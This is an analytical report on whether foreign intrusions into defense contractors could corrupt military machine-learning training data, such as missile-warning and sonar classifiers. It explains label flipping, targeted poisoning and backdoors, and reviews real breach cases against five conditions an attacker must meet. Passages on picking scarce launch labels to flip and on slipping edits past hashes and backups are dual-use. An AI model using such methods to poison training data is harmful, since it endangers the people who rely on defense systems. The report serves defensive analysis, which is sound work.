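# Tampering with military AI training data through intrusions into defense contractors

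## Contractors, training data and the difference between copying and altering

Data poisoning means changing the data or labels from which a machine-learning model learns so that the model behaves wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Data poisoning matters to the military because private companies build most American weapons and much of the software inside them, and foreign intelligence services have repeatedly broken into those companies to copy designs. An intruder who can copy a file can sometimes change it as well. If the file belongs to a training set, the change could affect a model that the armed forces rely on, perhaps one that helps to warn of missile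 attack. For that to happen, the intruder must succeed at several more steps after breaking in.

The companies together make up the defense industrial base. Prime contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman sign contracts directly with the Defense Department. Subcontractors and small suppliers work below them, some of them several contracts removed from the Pentagon. The Pentagon estimated that its 2025 contractor security rule would affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*, a review of the rule by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

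The type of government information determines where a company may keep it. Companies may hold two unclassified types on their own information systems. Federal contract information (FCI) is routine contract material not intended for publication, such as schedules and progress reports. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires to be protected, including many technical drawings and test results. An executive order set up the common program for handling CUI in November 2010, according to *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, published by CSIAC, a Defense Department information center. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explains that contractors must verify their security under the Pentagon's CMMC program when a contract requires them to store, process or transmit FCI or CUI on their own systems.

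A company needs a facility clearance to hold classified information, and may put it only on systems that the government has authorized for that purpose, which are kept separate from the company's email and office network. These systems follow different rules from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon program for checking contractors' security. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), CMMC exists to protect FCI and CUI.

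An intruder's chance of reaching a training set therefore depends a good deal on whether the data is classified. A set of labeled drone images marked CUI can be stored on a server in a supplier's office. Raw output from a missile-warning satellite is much more likely to be classified, and an intruder on the supplier's office network should not find it there.

### How a launch classifier learns

Many military recognition models learn by supervised learning. Developers give a training algorithm many labeled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. In symbols, it looks for the settings θ that minimize the average of ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) over all the examples, where x_i is an example, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The algorithm doesn't check the labels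 against reality, so it trains the model to match a wrong label in the same way as a correct one.

A model could sort infrared detections from satellites into missile launches and other heat sources, such as wildfires, gas flares, explosions and sunlight glinting off cloud. The Space Force has commissioned a similar system. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes a project to cut the number of false missile tracks that reach operators. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The new algorithms assess dozens of features of a track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and rate it as real or false in real time. A proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the system could drop 80 percent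 of the false ones without discarding any real events.

If the two monthly figures count the same kind of event, only five or six a month are real launches. A study set of 100,000 tracks with the same mix would contain about 83. Sodders does not give the split, and the study may well have used a higher share of real launches, but they are clearly the scarce examples, and that scarcity matters at almost every step of making the model.

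The project drew on data from the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust. Companies build such satellites; The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and York Space Systems as the developers of a newer missile-warning constellation. The readings go to ground systems, and the Space Force is moving them to FORGE, a government-owned system. Contractors also write parts of FORGE. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, credits the company SciTec with FORGE's data-processing applications. During collection, then, a contractor may hold sample readings that it needs for calibrating a sensor or testing its software, while the main stream goes to the government.

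Someone then has to label the data. For the false-track project, the labels seem to have come at least partly from operations, since the algorithms drew on operational data logs. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (2021) describes labeling in more detail for a civilian project that detects bolides, which are very bright meteors, in data from a lightning sensor on American weather satellites. The team ran a simpler filter for over a year and used the confirmed bolides as positive examples. For negative examples, they took a random sample of everything else. They knew the filter had missed some bolides, so a few of the negatives would be mislabeled. They accepted this because they estimated that more than 99 percent of the negatives were right and because their model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, tolerates some mislabeling. A launch dataset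 probably contains similar honest mistakes. A few malicious labels would be harder to spot among them, but might also have less effect. Labeling is a natural task to contract out, and a company that does it needs both access to the data and permission to write labels.

Developers then curate the data by removing duplicates, repairing or dropping bad records, balancing the classes and setting some examples aside for testing. Where real events are scarce, they may add simulated ones. *GURU* (2026) uses simulated data for a related problem, detecting satellite maneuvers. Its simulator produced about 200,000 records in three classes, and a classifier trained only on these reached precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it detects) between 0.95 and 1.00 in each class. A missile-warning developer that used simulated data would also have to protect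 the simulator, since a change to it could alter every record it produces. Simulated data may also have a lower security classification than real data, depending on what the simulator reveals about the sensor, and could then be stored on a less isolated network.

Between training runs, the dataset is stored on a contractor's development server or in a government environment that the contractor's engineers log into. This is probably when it is exposed for longest. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the National Security Agency and US and foreign partner agencies, warns about data that organizations fail to protect after taking it in, and names defense contractors among its intended readers.

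The developer usually trains the model. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports that Northrop Grumman developed the false-track algorithms and that the plan was to put them into the SBIRS ground stations and start operational use in 2025. Reim and Sodders both wrote while that was still a plan, so their accounts do not establish that the model went into service. More than one company may be involved in training. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) mentions two pairings for AI in missile defense, Northrop Grumman with the AI firm Camgian and BAE with Scale AI. Each partner that needs the training data may hold another copy of it.

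The developer tests the model on the examples set aside earlier, and the government may run its own tests before accepting the model. Contractors may hold both the training set and the test set.

The cycle repeats because the data change. The Space Force has just retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, a 1970s design (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), and new constellations are on the way. A classifier fitted to the old sensors may do worse on the new ones. Lt. Col. Dan Groller, who manages FORGE, told Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that "by design we should never be done." He meant the ground system's software, but a model that depends on the system's data would also need continual updates. Each retraining adds new data and accesses the old data again, which is why NSA wants verification repeated each time.

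### Reading a file and changing it

Confidentiality means that information does not reach people who should not have it, and integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorization. An intruder needs only read access to break confidentiality, but needs write access, the ability to change or delete stored files, to break integrity. Well-run systems grant read and write access separately, so an analyst may be able to open a dataset that only a few accounts can alter.

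Suppose a foreign service copies the whole set of launch tracks. It learns what American satellites can detect and how well, which is a serious loss, but the contractor's own copy is unchanged, and a classifier trained on it next month will work as well as it would have anyway. If the service instead changes some of the labels in place, no data is missing, and any harm appears in a model that somebody trains later, perhaps in another organization that never had an intruder. The contractor cannot make stolen data secret again, but if it discovers tampering, it can restore a clean copy and retrain, provided that it kept one and can work out when the tampering began.

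Vassilev and colleagues point out that access to training data may be crucial even to an attacker who cannot modify anything, because knowledge of the system allows stronger attacks. A service that has studied stolen launch tracks is better placed to work out what the classifier would overlook. This would be evasion rather than poisoning, because the model itself would be unaltered.

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning that changes only the labels of training examples, so that a real launch is labeled "wildfire." An attacker may want to degrade the model's performance overall or to change its answers on a few chosen cases, which researchers call targeted poisoning. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a 2017 demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues treat as the first of its kind, researchers added a small patch to some training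 images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put images with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen.

Backdoors are harder to use because the attacker needs some control over the live input as well as the training data. That control is hard to get with most systems. Missile warning is an exception, since the state that poisons the classifier could also be the one that launches the missile. However, physics limits how much a state can change the appearance of a rocket plume, and no public evidence suggests that any state has tried to match a plume to a planted trigger.

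Some writers use "poisoning" more broadly. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes tampering with ready-made models and with reference sources such as Wikipedia, and argues that an attacker often needs no break-in because it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. This is persuasive for models that learn from the open web, but it applies poorly to the launch classifier because nobody gathers missile-warning tracks from public websites. Unless the developer starts from someone else's pre-trained model, the attacker has to get inside a protected system or recruit an insider.

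### Five conditions for corrupting a fielded model

Before an intrusion at a contractor corrupts a model in military use, all of the following must hold:

1. The intruder reaches the training data.
2. The intruder can write to it.
3. The change enters the version used for training.
4. The model learns the change.
5. Testing misses it.

The same conditions apply to every espionage and sabotage case in the later sections, and an attack must meet all of them to corrupt a model. If each had an even chance of being met once the earlier ones were, about 3 attacks in 100 would succeed. These odds are invented, and a patient intruder who studied the contractor's habits could improve several of them at once, but they show why a long record of successful break-ins does not imply a similar record of corrupted models.

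Breaking into a company's network is easier than reaching a particular dataset inside it. For the launch classifier, the intruder would have to find the labeled tracks among the contractor's other files and, if the tracks are classified, cross from the office network to a separate one. Sodders does not say whose machines held the 100,000 tracks in the study, or how the Space Force classified them. Altering the tracks would also require an account with write access, which an engineer might not have but an administrator probably would.

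Even a successful edit may never affect a model. Developers often train from a frozen copy of the data, so a change made to the live store after the freeze has no effect until the next retraining, and restoring a backup may erase it before then. NSA recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that no longer match if the file changes, and digital signatures on each approved revision. It also advises developers to check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database, and to abort the run if the check fails. These measures would stop a good deal of tampering, but they compare the data with an earlier reference, so they miss edits made before that reference was created and edits signed with a stolen key.

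Whether the model then learns the change depends on how many examples carry it and which ones. Random errors tend to cancel out, as the bolide team expected, but an attacker can choose which labels to change. If the study set did hold about 83 launches, flipping the labels on eight of them would alter less than 0.01 percent of the tracks but nearly a tenth of the launches. These proportions don't show whether that would be enough to shift the classifier, though experiments on other models, discussed later, give some idea.

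Testing catches crude attacks better than careful ones. Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, while Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against." It is even harder to detect when the test set is small. A classifier that misses none of 83 test launches could still, at 95 percent confidence, have a true miss rate of up to about 3.6 percent, and its misses might all involve one type of missile. If the test tracks came from the same altered store, the model would score higher by repeating the wrong labels. A small test set does help the defender in one way, because a team can check 83 launches by hand against an independent record, which nobody could do for 100,000 tracks.

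A corrupted classifier also would not necessarily cause the military to miss an attack, because ground radars look for the same missiles. An officer quoted by Sodders describes matching a SBIRS detection to radar data. The protection this gives depends on how much checking people and other sensors continue to do. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into alerts about space and missile threats. According to Military Times, the alerts should be able to support an analyst's decision or feed automated workflows, and the software should display results within five seconds of receiving the data.

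## Thefts of aircraft designs and submarine sensor data

Court papers describe one theft from American defense contractors in unusual detail. In March 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman based in Canada, pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China to break into US companies' computers and export military data. The group took files on the C-17, a transport aircraft Boeing built for the Air Force, and on two stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35. Much less is public about a theft from a Navy contractor in early 2018, but it is more relevant to AI because the stolen material reportedly included sensor data.

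### How Su Bin's group chose its targets

Su owned Lode-Tech, which specialized in aircraft cable harnesses and had only a handful of employees, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. Lode-Tech represented a Kansas City firm whose equipment had served on the Polaris and Patriot missile programs, and it had shared space with Boeing at a Beijing aviation show, according to Carr (2014) in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*. Carr argues that such relationships put Su in an excellent position to recognize valuable data. Carr also took the two hackers for mercenaries, but two years later officials identified them as Chinese military officers in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*.

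Su began by identifying people and companies to target. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he sent one of the hackers an e-mail headed "Target" on December 14, 2009, with the names and positions of American executives attached. Three days later he sent e-mail addresses and details of four people connected with a European company. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) summarizes an FBI agent's account that the hackers usually gained access by e-mailing a link to malicious code.

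Once inside a network, the hacker e-mailed Su lists of the files and folders he could reach and asked which ones mattered. One archive he sent in January 2010 held at least four of these directory listings. Two were about 321 and 1,381 pages long, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Su sent back a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. Prosecutors argued that Su's choices saved the hacker from downloading and examining files the group did not need.

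This division of labor made it much easier to find particular files in a large network. Su could judge many files from their names alone. At least 19 of the items he highlighted had "test" or "testing" in their names, including a compatibility report and a spreadsheet on C-17 load testing. Someone who understood machine learning could search a listing for training data in the same way, but could not tell from a list of file names whether the hacker's account could change the files.

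Su also translated stolen documents and put prices on categories of C-17 data after showing some of the files to experts in China. The group addressed reports on its work to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, which handled intelligence. Su also wanted to make money, and The Register (2014) reports an allegation that he tried to sell material to Chinese state-owned companies. He said he had earned nothing from the scheme. In July 2016 a federal judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months, and Su had asked for 30.

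### How long the access lasted and how much the group took

The plea agreement dates the conspiracy from October 2008 to May 2014, but the US Department of Justice's press release about the plea, *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*, has it ending in March 2014. Both periods describe how long the group worked together, which could be much longer than its access to any one network. CNN (2019) claims that the hackers had three years of unfettered access to Boeing before anyone discovered them, but the facts that Su admitted in his plea include no such figure. Nextgov puts the theft of the C-17 data in 2010. CNN's and Nextgov's accounts could both be true, since an intruder can keep access long after copying files.

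The file count is even less certain. Air Force investigators state that Su helped the hackers steal more than 630,000 files from Boeing. The Register, which quotes the 2014 criminal complaint, attributes that number to the hackers, along with a total size of 65 gigabytes. In their sentencing reply, prosecutors wrote that the hacker had claimed 85,000 files related to the C-17, and they did not explain the difference. One number may count folders and the other files, or the hackers may have made the two claims at different times. The total size doesn't show which count is right, because 65 gigabytes averages about 100 kilobytes per file for the larger count and 760 kilobytes for the smaller, and both are plausible for a mixture of documents and drawings.

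The hackers had a reason to exaggerate, because they were reporting to the people who would judge their work, but the intrusion was real. The Register notes that one of their file listings matched Boeing's systems, and the news site Security Affairs quotes their account of moving through Boeing's internal network to reach the C-17 files.

Prosecutors closely documented a far smaller set of files, including seven C-17 technical orders, the official manuals for operating and maintaining the aircraft. Col. Amanda Myers, who directed the C-17 program for the Air Force, estimated that the seven would cost about $1.9 million to produce. An expert for the defense put the cost at about $742,000, but he had not examined the manuals.

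Nextgov found no evidence that the stolen C-17 data included classified information. According to the sentencing papers, in November 2011 Su edited a report on an unnamed military program that prosecutors call Project A. The report described the stolen material as "the highest-level classification we have seen of all the US military materials." Taken literally, this would mean the hackers had reached classified data. But the report also included a request for support to continue the work, which gave its writers a motive to play up the material. In the plea agreement, Su admitted only that the information was subject to export restrictions. The report is therefore weak evidence that the group crossed from an office network to a classified one.

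### The F-35 and F-22 files

The official evidence about the F-35 mainly concerns a flight test plan, which Lockheed Martin and its partners used to decide how many aircraft to test, with which instruments and for how many hours. John Korstian, the Lockheed engineer responsible for the plan, stated that it took nearly 60,000 hours of work. Su translated parts of it into Chinese and e-mailed the translation to one of the hackers in May 2012. The plan also described how the program would transmit, store and process its test data. A thief could use that description to locate the recordings, although prosecutors did not allege that the group took them.

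The F-22 evidence consists of five images of a training presentation about the device that ejects missiles from the aircraft's internal bay. The supplier EDO prepared the presentation, which has more than 140 pages, for an informal training session in 2004, and it was still useful to a foreign military six years later. AI training data can stay on a contractor's server for just as long after a project ends.

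Press accounts claim more than the court papers. CNN reports the theft of tens of thousands of files on the two fighters. The Register reports about 220 megabytes of F-22 data, roughly a third of one percent of the claimed C-17 haul. If CNN's figure is right, most of those files either were very small or concerned the F-35. AIN (2016), an aviation news outlet, links the stolen data to the design of China's FC-31 fighter, which looks like the F-35. The resemblance is weak evidence on its own, because engineers trying to hide aircraft from radar tend to arrive at similar shapes. Su's plea agreement contains no claim about the FC-31.

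Defense News (2016) reports that the fighter data came from companies other than Boeing. Prosecutors acknowledged in a footnote to their sentencing reply that they could not say which company's computers some of the files had been stolen from, because prime contractors and subcontractors had worked on the projects together.

Shared files help a thief more than a saboteur. A thief who wants to read a test plan can take any complete copy, and so can target the partner with the weakest security. A saboteur has to alter the copy the developer trains on, or one that later feeds into it. Changing an old extract at a subcontractor has no effect if nobody will use it again. But when investigators don't know whose copy the intruder opened, they don't know whose files to check for changes.

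### Why an aircraft drawing is not training data

The first of the five conditions is that the intruder reaches the training data. Su's partners reached engineering data. Boeing's servers in Orange County, California, contained the detailed files needed to make the C-17's parts. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that the stolen files included detailed drawings and measurements of the wings and fuselage. Neither the plea agreement nor the sentencing reply identifies any of the files as training data.

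Factories make aircraft parts from design drawings. A classifier needs many labeled examples of how an aircraft looks from different angles, in poor light or through a particular sensor, and a drawing of a C-17 wing provides none. If someone changed a dimension on the drawing, the factory might make a bad part, but a model trained on infrared detections would be unaffected.

Engineering files can still enter training indirectly. A developer who lacks photographs of an aircraft can build a three-dimensional model from its drawings and use software to generate thousands of labeled images. An error in the drawings could then appear in every image. A contractor could also use technical orders, which are text, to train a language model that answers maintenance crews' questions. The load-testing spreadsheet may have held measurements that an engineer could use to fit a model of structural wear.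 But nothing in Su's plea agreement indicates that anyone trained a model on the stolen files, so on the public evidence his case does not meet the first condition.

### The Navy contractor and its sensor data

In early 2018 hackers stole data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, the Navy's research and engineering center for submarines and underwater weapons. The Washington Post made the theft public. The theft differs from the Su Bin case because the stolen material reportedly included sensor data, and many military classifiers are trained on sensor recordings.

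Passive sonar, for example, listens without emitting sound. An underwater microphone measures changes in pressure many times a second. A developer can cut the recording into short windows and calculate the energy at each frequency in each window. Ships and submarines leave regular patterns in these measurements. A propeller with n blades that turns r times a second tends to produce a tone at n × r cycles per second, so five blades turning twice a second give a tone at 10 hertz, often with others at multiples of it. Engines and pumps add their own tones. In the notation of the launch classifier, x_i would be the energy at each frequency in one window and y_i the type of vessel that made the sound.

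The label for a recording has to come from outside the recording. For example, the Navy's own submarine may have been at a known position during an exercise, a lookout may have seen the ship, or an experienced analyst may have recognized the sound. Without such an identification, developers cannot use the recording for ordinary supervised training. It may still be useful, because they can first train a model to find general patterns in unlabeled recordings and then teach it the classes with a smaller labeled set. An attacker who wanted to interfere with that first stage would have to alter the recordings themselves, since they have no labels.

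An attacker can mislabel a great deal of training data by changing the label on one recording. An hour of sound cut into ten-second windows gives 360 examples. If they all take their label from a single entry in a table, changing that entry from "submarine" to "merchant ship" mislabels all 360. Testing could easily miss the change. If the developer divides the windows at random between the training set and the test set, both sets will contain parts of the same recording with the same wrong label. Keeping each recording entirely in one set avoids this overlap but does not correct the label.

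Recordings are also hard to replace. The Air Force could estimate the cost of rewriting seven C-17 manuals, but no amount of money would re-create the sound of a particular foreign submarine on a particular day. If the only copy of the identification is wrong, the developer may be unable to check it by repeating the observation. The problem is worst for rarely recorded vessels and missile launches.

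The 2018 theft therefore comes closer than Su's to meeting the first condition, though it doesn't clearly meet it. "Sensor data" could mean labeled recordings ready for training or raw output that the company used to check whether equipment worked. It is also unclear whether anyone trained a model on the company's copy. If the Navy kept the originals and trained on those, the hackers had reached the right kind of data but not the copy used for training. If the company was building a classifier, its copy could have been the training set.

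### Evidence of reading and silence about writing

Su pleaded guilty to an offense that covers obtaining information from computers without authorization and exporting controlled data without a license. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law on computer intrusion, has a separate offense of causing damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data, but Su's plea did not include it. The earlier charges also concerned secrecy. The US Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Grand Jury Indicts Chinese National In Computer Hacking Scheme* (2014) describes five counts covering unauthorized access, illegal export and the theft of trade secrets.

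The hackers must have been able to do more than read files on some machines. Su admitted that his partner used techniques to avoid detection while keeping his access, and an intruder who relies on malicious code has to run it somewhere. This does not establish that they could alter engineering files, because an account that can run a program on an office computer may have no write access to the server that stores the drawings.

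Su modified one document, the F-35 test plan, but he was working on a stolen copy. When the FBI showed Korstian the version from Su's e-mail, Korstian found numerous differences from the plan that Lockheed had finalized in August 2001. Su's version had a different team logo and export certification number, and it included pictures of a modified Boeing 737 that did not exist in 2001. The hackers may have stolen a later edition, or the group may have combined several documents. Nothing in Korstian's statement suggests that anyone changed Lockheed's own file. He could spot the differences because he had been responsible for the original and could compare the two versions, but a contractor with 100,000 labeled tracks is unlikely to employ anyone who knows each label that well.

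Su's group probably did not alter the contractors' data. Its members wanted to sell copies and keep stealing, and a changed file could have alerted an engineer to the intrusion. They also described their achievements at length in reports to the Chinese military, and would probably have mentioned successful sabotage there. Prosecutors quoted those reports but did not allege sabotage.

This reasoning applies only to the three people in the case. Much of the evidence against Su came from e-mails about what to steal and what it was worth, which would not show whether another team had used the same access for a different purpose. Boeing could have ruled that out only by comparing its remaining files with copies made before the break-in, and neither the plea agreement nor the sentencing reply describes such a comparison. The Navy's contractor would have faced the same task in 2018. If the hackers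 could write to its files as well as read them, the company would have needed an independent copy of the recordings and any labels to check for changes.

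## Intrusions that gave administrator rights

The public record does not show whether Su Bin's partners could have changed the files they copied. A later case is clearer because investigators published the kinds of account that the intruders had taken over. In October 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the NSA issued a joint advisory, AA22-277A, about an unnamed defense organization. According to CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022), several groups had probably entered the network, and intruders had access for about a year. They were using an administrator account within hours of getting in.

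### A year inside a defense organization

The intruders reached the organization's e-mail server by mid-January 2021, but CISA could not determine how. Within four hours they had searched mailboxes and used the administrator account to connect to the mail system. They returned in early February, and four days later they began three days of work on the network. They collected sensitive files about the organization's contracts from the shared drives and stored them on the mail server in pieces of about 3 megabytes, ready to send out. They also seem to have exported the index of every file on one drive, which would have served the same purpose as the directory listings that Su marked up.

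In early March intruders exploited four flaws in the mail server's software to install 17 web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server through a web page. Later that month they put a remote-control program on the mail server and two other machines. From late July to mid-October they used a custom tool to send the remaining sensitive files to a cloud folder. The tool's settings contained the locations of the documents they wanted and the logins to open them, so someone had studied the organization's storage beforehand.

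CISA started work on the network in November 2021, more than nine months after the first known access. Intruders still had access in mid-January 2022, and CISA thinks they probably relied on valid logins. NSA (2022) states that CISA and an outside response company discovered the activity "during a hunt," which normally means a search for intruders who have not set off an alarm. The advisory calls the same work incident response, which normally begins after someone notices a problem. Neither account explains what prompted the work.

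The advisory does not separate the groups' activities, so perhaps no single group had all of this access. It concerns the organization's enterprise network, or ordinary business systems, and describes the stolen files as sensitive. It does not indicate that anyone reached a classified system.

### What a stolen account can change

People who use a shared drive usually need to save files there as well as open them, so an account that can read a working folder can often write to it too. This is the main reason to think a thief could also have tampered with data, though its strength depends on the account.

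An intruder who takes over an ordinary user's account can change whatever that employee can change. At a company that labels infrared tracks, the engineer who assigns the labels has write access to them, and an accountant should not. If an intruder steals the engineer's login, any false labels the intruder enters will appear under the engineer's name, mixed in with genuine work. The intruders in CISA's case also used a former employee's account to reach the mail system. Such accounts are useful to intruders because their owners are no longer there to notice strange activity.

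A service account belongs to a program or machine instead of a person. The intruders took over one used by the organization's multifunction devices (probably office printers that also scan) and gave it a role that let it open other people's mailboxes. In a machine-learning project, the program that loads new sensor data into the training set has a similar account. That account needs write access to much of the set and may make thousands of changes a night. An analyst reviewing those changes would have trouble spotting eight false labels.

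Administrators can usually change permissions. If a folder is closed to them, they may be able to open it by editing its access list or resetting the password of someone who can use it. They often control the logs as well. But they have these powers only over the systems they administer. Someone who runs the mail server can open every mailbox but have no rights on the file server. A domain administrator, who controls all the computers and accounts that share one login system, can usually reach both. CISA calls the stolen account "Admin 1" and describes its use on the mail system, but does not say what else it controlled.

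A stolen domain administrator account would very probably give write access to any of the launch classifier's training data kept on that domain. The login of a labeler or a data-loading program would give that access directly. A theft through some other employee's account would be weak evidence that the thief could alter the labels.

### Arrangements that prevent changes

A read-only share is a folder that a server lets other computers read but not edit. On Windows networks, a person connecting to a shared folder gets the stricter of the share's permissions and the file's, so a user whose file permissions allow editing still can't edit through a read-only share. The share's limits don't apply to someone logged in directly at the server, so they offer little protection against that server's administrator. Marking an individual file read-only protects it even less. CISA found that the intruders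 had forced the deletion of read-only files, apparently archives they had made themselves.

A contractor can also keep its labels in a separate system with its own accounts. An intruder who controls the file server could then damage the sensor recordings, but could not relabel a launch as a wildfire. This protection fails if both systems accept the same login or if employees use the same password for both.

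Versioned storage keeps the old copy of a file whenever someone saves a new one. An intruder can still change the labels, and the next training run may well use the changed version, but the original labels survive for comparison. If an administrator can erase the old copies, so can an intruder with that administrator's account. Some storage systems therefore block everyone, including administrators, from deleting or overwriting a version for a fixed period.

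Offline masters are copies on disks or tapes with no connection to the network, so a stolen account can't alter them. They help only if they predate the tampering and the developer trains from them or compares the working copy with them. Suppose the organization in CISA's case had kept each backup for 90 days. When CISA arrived in November 2021, the oldest backup would have dated from August, more than six months after the intruders got in, and a label changed in February would have been wrong in every copy. A contractor can't know when an intrusion will begin, so it would need to keep dated masters for years.

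A classified network gives the most protection, because an administrator of the office network should have no account on it. But if a supplier labels unclassified images on its office network and the government later copies them to a classified system for training, any false labels are copied too.

The separation also depends on people following the rules. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) opened an investigation into classified information that a Santa Barbara laboratory in the nuclear weapons complex processed on unapproved systems. The notice does not describe an intrusion. But data on an unapproved system may lack the isolation that makes classified networks hard to reach, and a contractor that doesn't know the data is there won't check it.

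The advisory recommends some of these protections, including dividing networks by function and giving each user only the access their job requires. It also advises companies to compare their device settings with recent backups to find unauthorized changes. It does not recommend the same comparison for documents or datasets, perhaps because the agencies were responding to a theft.

### Ability to write and evidence of writing

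The intruders installed programs on the organization's machines, stored archives on its mail server, expanded the service account's permissions and probably shut down a security feature. All of these changes are consistent with theft. CISA does not report that anyone altered a contract, a drawing or a dataset, but it also does not report that anyone compared the remaining files with older copies, so alterations could have gone unnoticed.

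Without a clean copy, investigators need a log of every change to find an altered label. Many companies don't keep such logs on their file servers because the logs grow quickly and few people read them. A file's last-modified date is poor evidence if the intruder controlled the server, since an administrator can often reset it. In this case the intruders also deleted or modified traces of their activity.

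The absence of reported tampering is some evidence that none occurred. Two teams of investigators worked on the network, and the actions they reconstructed are consistent with theft. But the most detailed part of their reconstruction covers only three days in February 2021, and the intruders stayed for about a year. A reasonable conclusion is that they probably did not alter the organization's data but could have altered at least some of it. For an organization with training data on the same network, the second of the five conditions might well have been met.

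### Write access to a research database

Intruders at a medical research institution gained write access to something closer to a table of labels. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, describe a group that Google tracks as UNC6508 and links to China. Its targets included universities, hospitals and military health institutions in North America. In September 2023 someone compromised the institution's server for REDCap, a web application researchers use to build databases and surveys. The activity continued until November 2025.

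Three months after the first compromise, the group installed malware that recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in. The malware inserted itself into each new version of REDCap, so upgrading the software did not remove it. Some logins worked on both REDCap and the domain, and more than a year after getting in, the group used the stolen credentials to enter a domain administrator's account. It then created a mail rule that secretly forwarded messages containing chosen terms to an outside account. The terms covered military strategy, artificial intelligence, uncrewed vehicles and offensive cyber programs, along with medical subjects such as the chikungunya virus.

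The malware could run any query the group sent to the database and put new files on the server. It also hid the stolen passwords in one of REDCap's own database tables, which is direct evidence that it wrote to the database. REDCap has to save research records for its users, so an intruder working through it could probably have changed those records too. Whitsell and colleagues attribute the campaign to espionage and report no altered records and no access to classified systems.

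If a military research team had kept labels for a classifier in that database, the intruders would have met the first condition and probably the second. A team that retrained its model every three months would have done so eight times during the intrusion, and each run could have used altered labels. A defense contractor may be a harder target because it can keep its labeling system off the public internet, while medical researchers often need to collect data from patients and partner institutions. But a reused password would defeat separate labeling accounts at a contractor just as it did at the research institution.

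### The SharePoint breach at the nuclear weapons agency

In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, software for storing and sharing documents, before Microsoft had fixed it. One of the victims was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reports that Ben Dietderich, the department's press secretary, confirmed the breach of NNSA's network. The department said the effects began on July 18 and were minimal, according to a statement in beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*.

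Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who was not aware of any sensitive or classified information being compromised. CPO Magazine notes that anonymous sources also told the Washington Post that the breach did not compromise classified information. The available evidence therefore suggests that the hackers did not reach classified data, but it comes from unnamed sources, and Bloomberg published only five days after the attack began. In that time, an agency can sometimes identify which servers the hackers entered, but checking every document on them for changes would normally take longer.

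Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reports that Microsoft identified three Chinese groups exploiting the flaws from as early as July 7. Microsoft was describing the wider campaign, so its statement makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a Chinese group breached NNSA. The Dutch security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised servers at over 148 organizations, according to CPO Magazine.

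Salem also says the flaw lets an attacker run code on the server. Such an attacker can often edit the stored documents, depending on the rights of the account that runs SharePoint. According to Quartz, the attack affected only organizations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, not Microsoft's cloud customers, so keeping data in-house does not always make it safer. The published accounts don't establish whether the hackers gained administrator rights at NNSA or whether the affected servers held any training data. NNSA's case is thus much weaker evidence of write access than CISA's.

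### Contractors as targets in 2026

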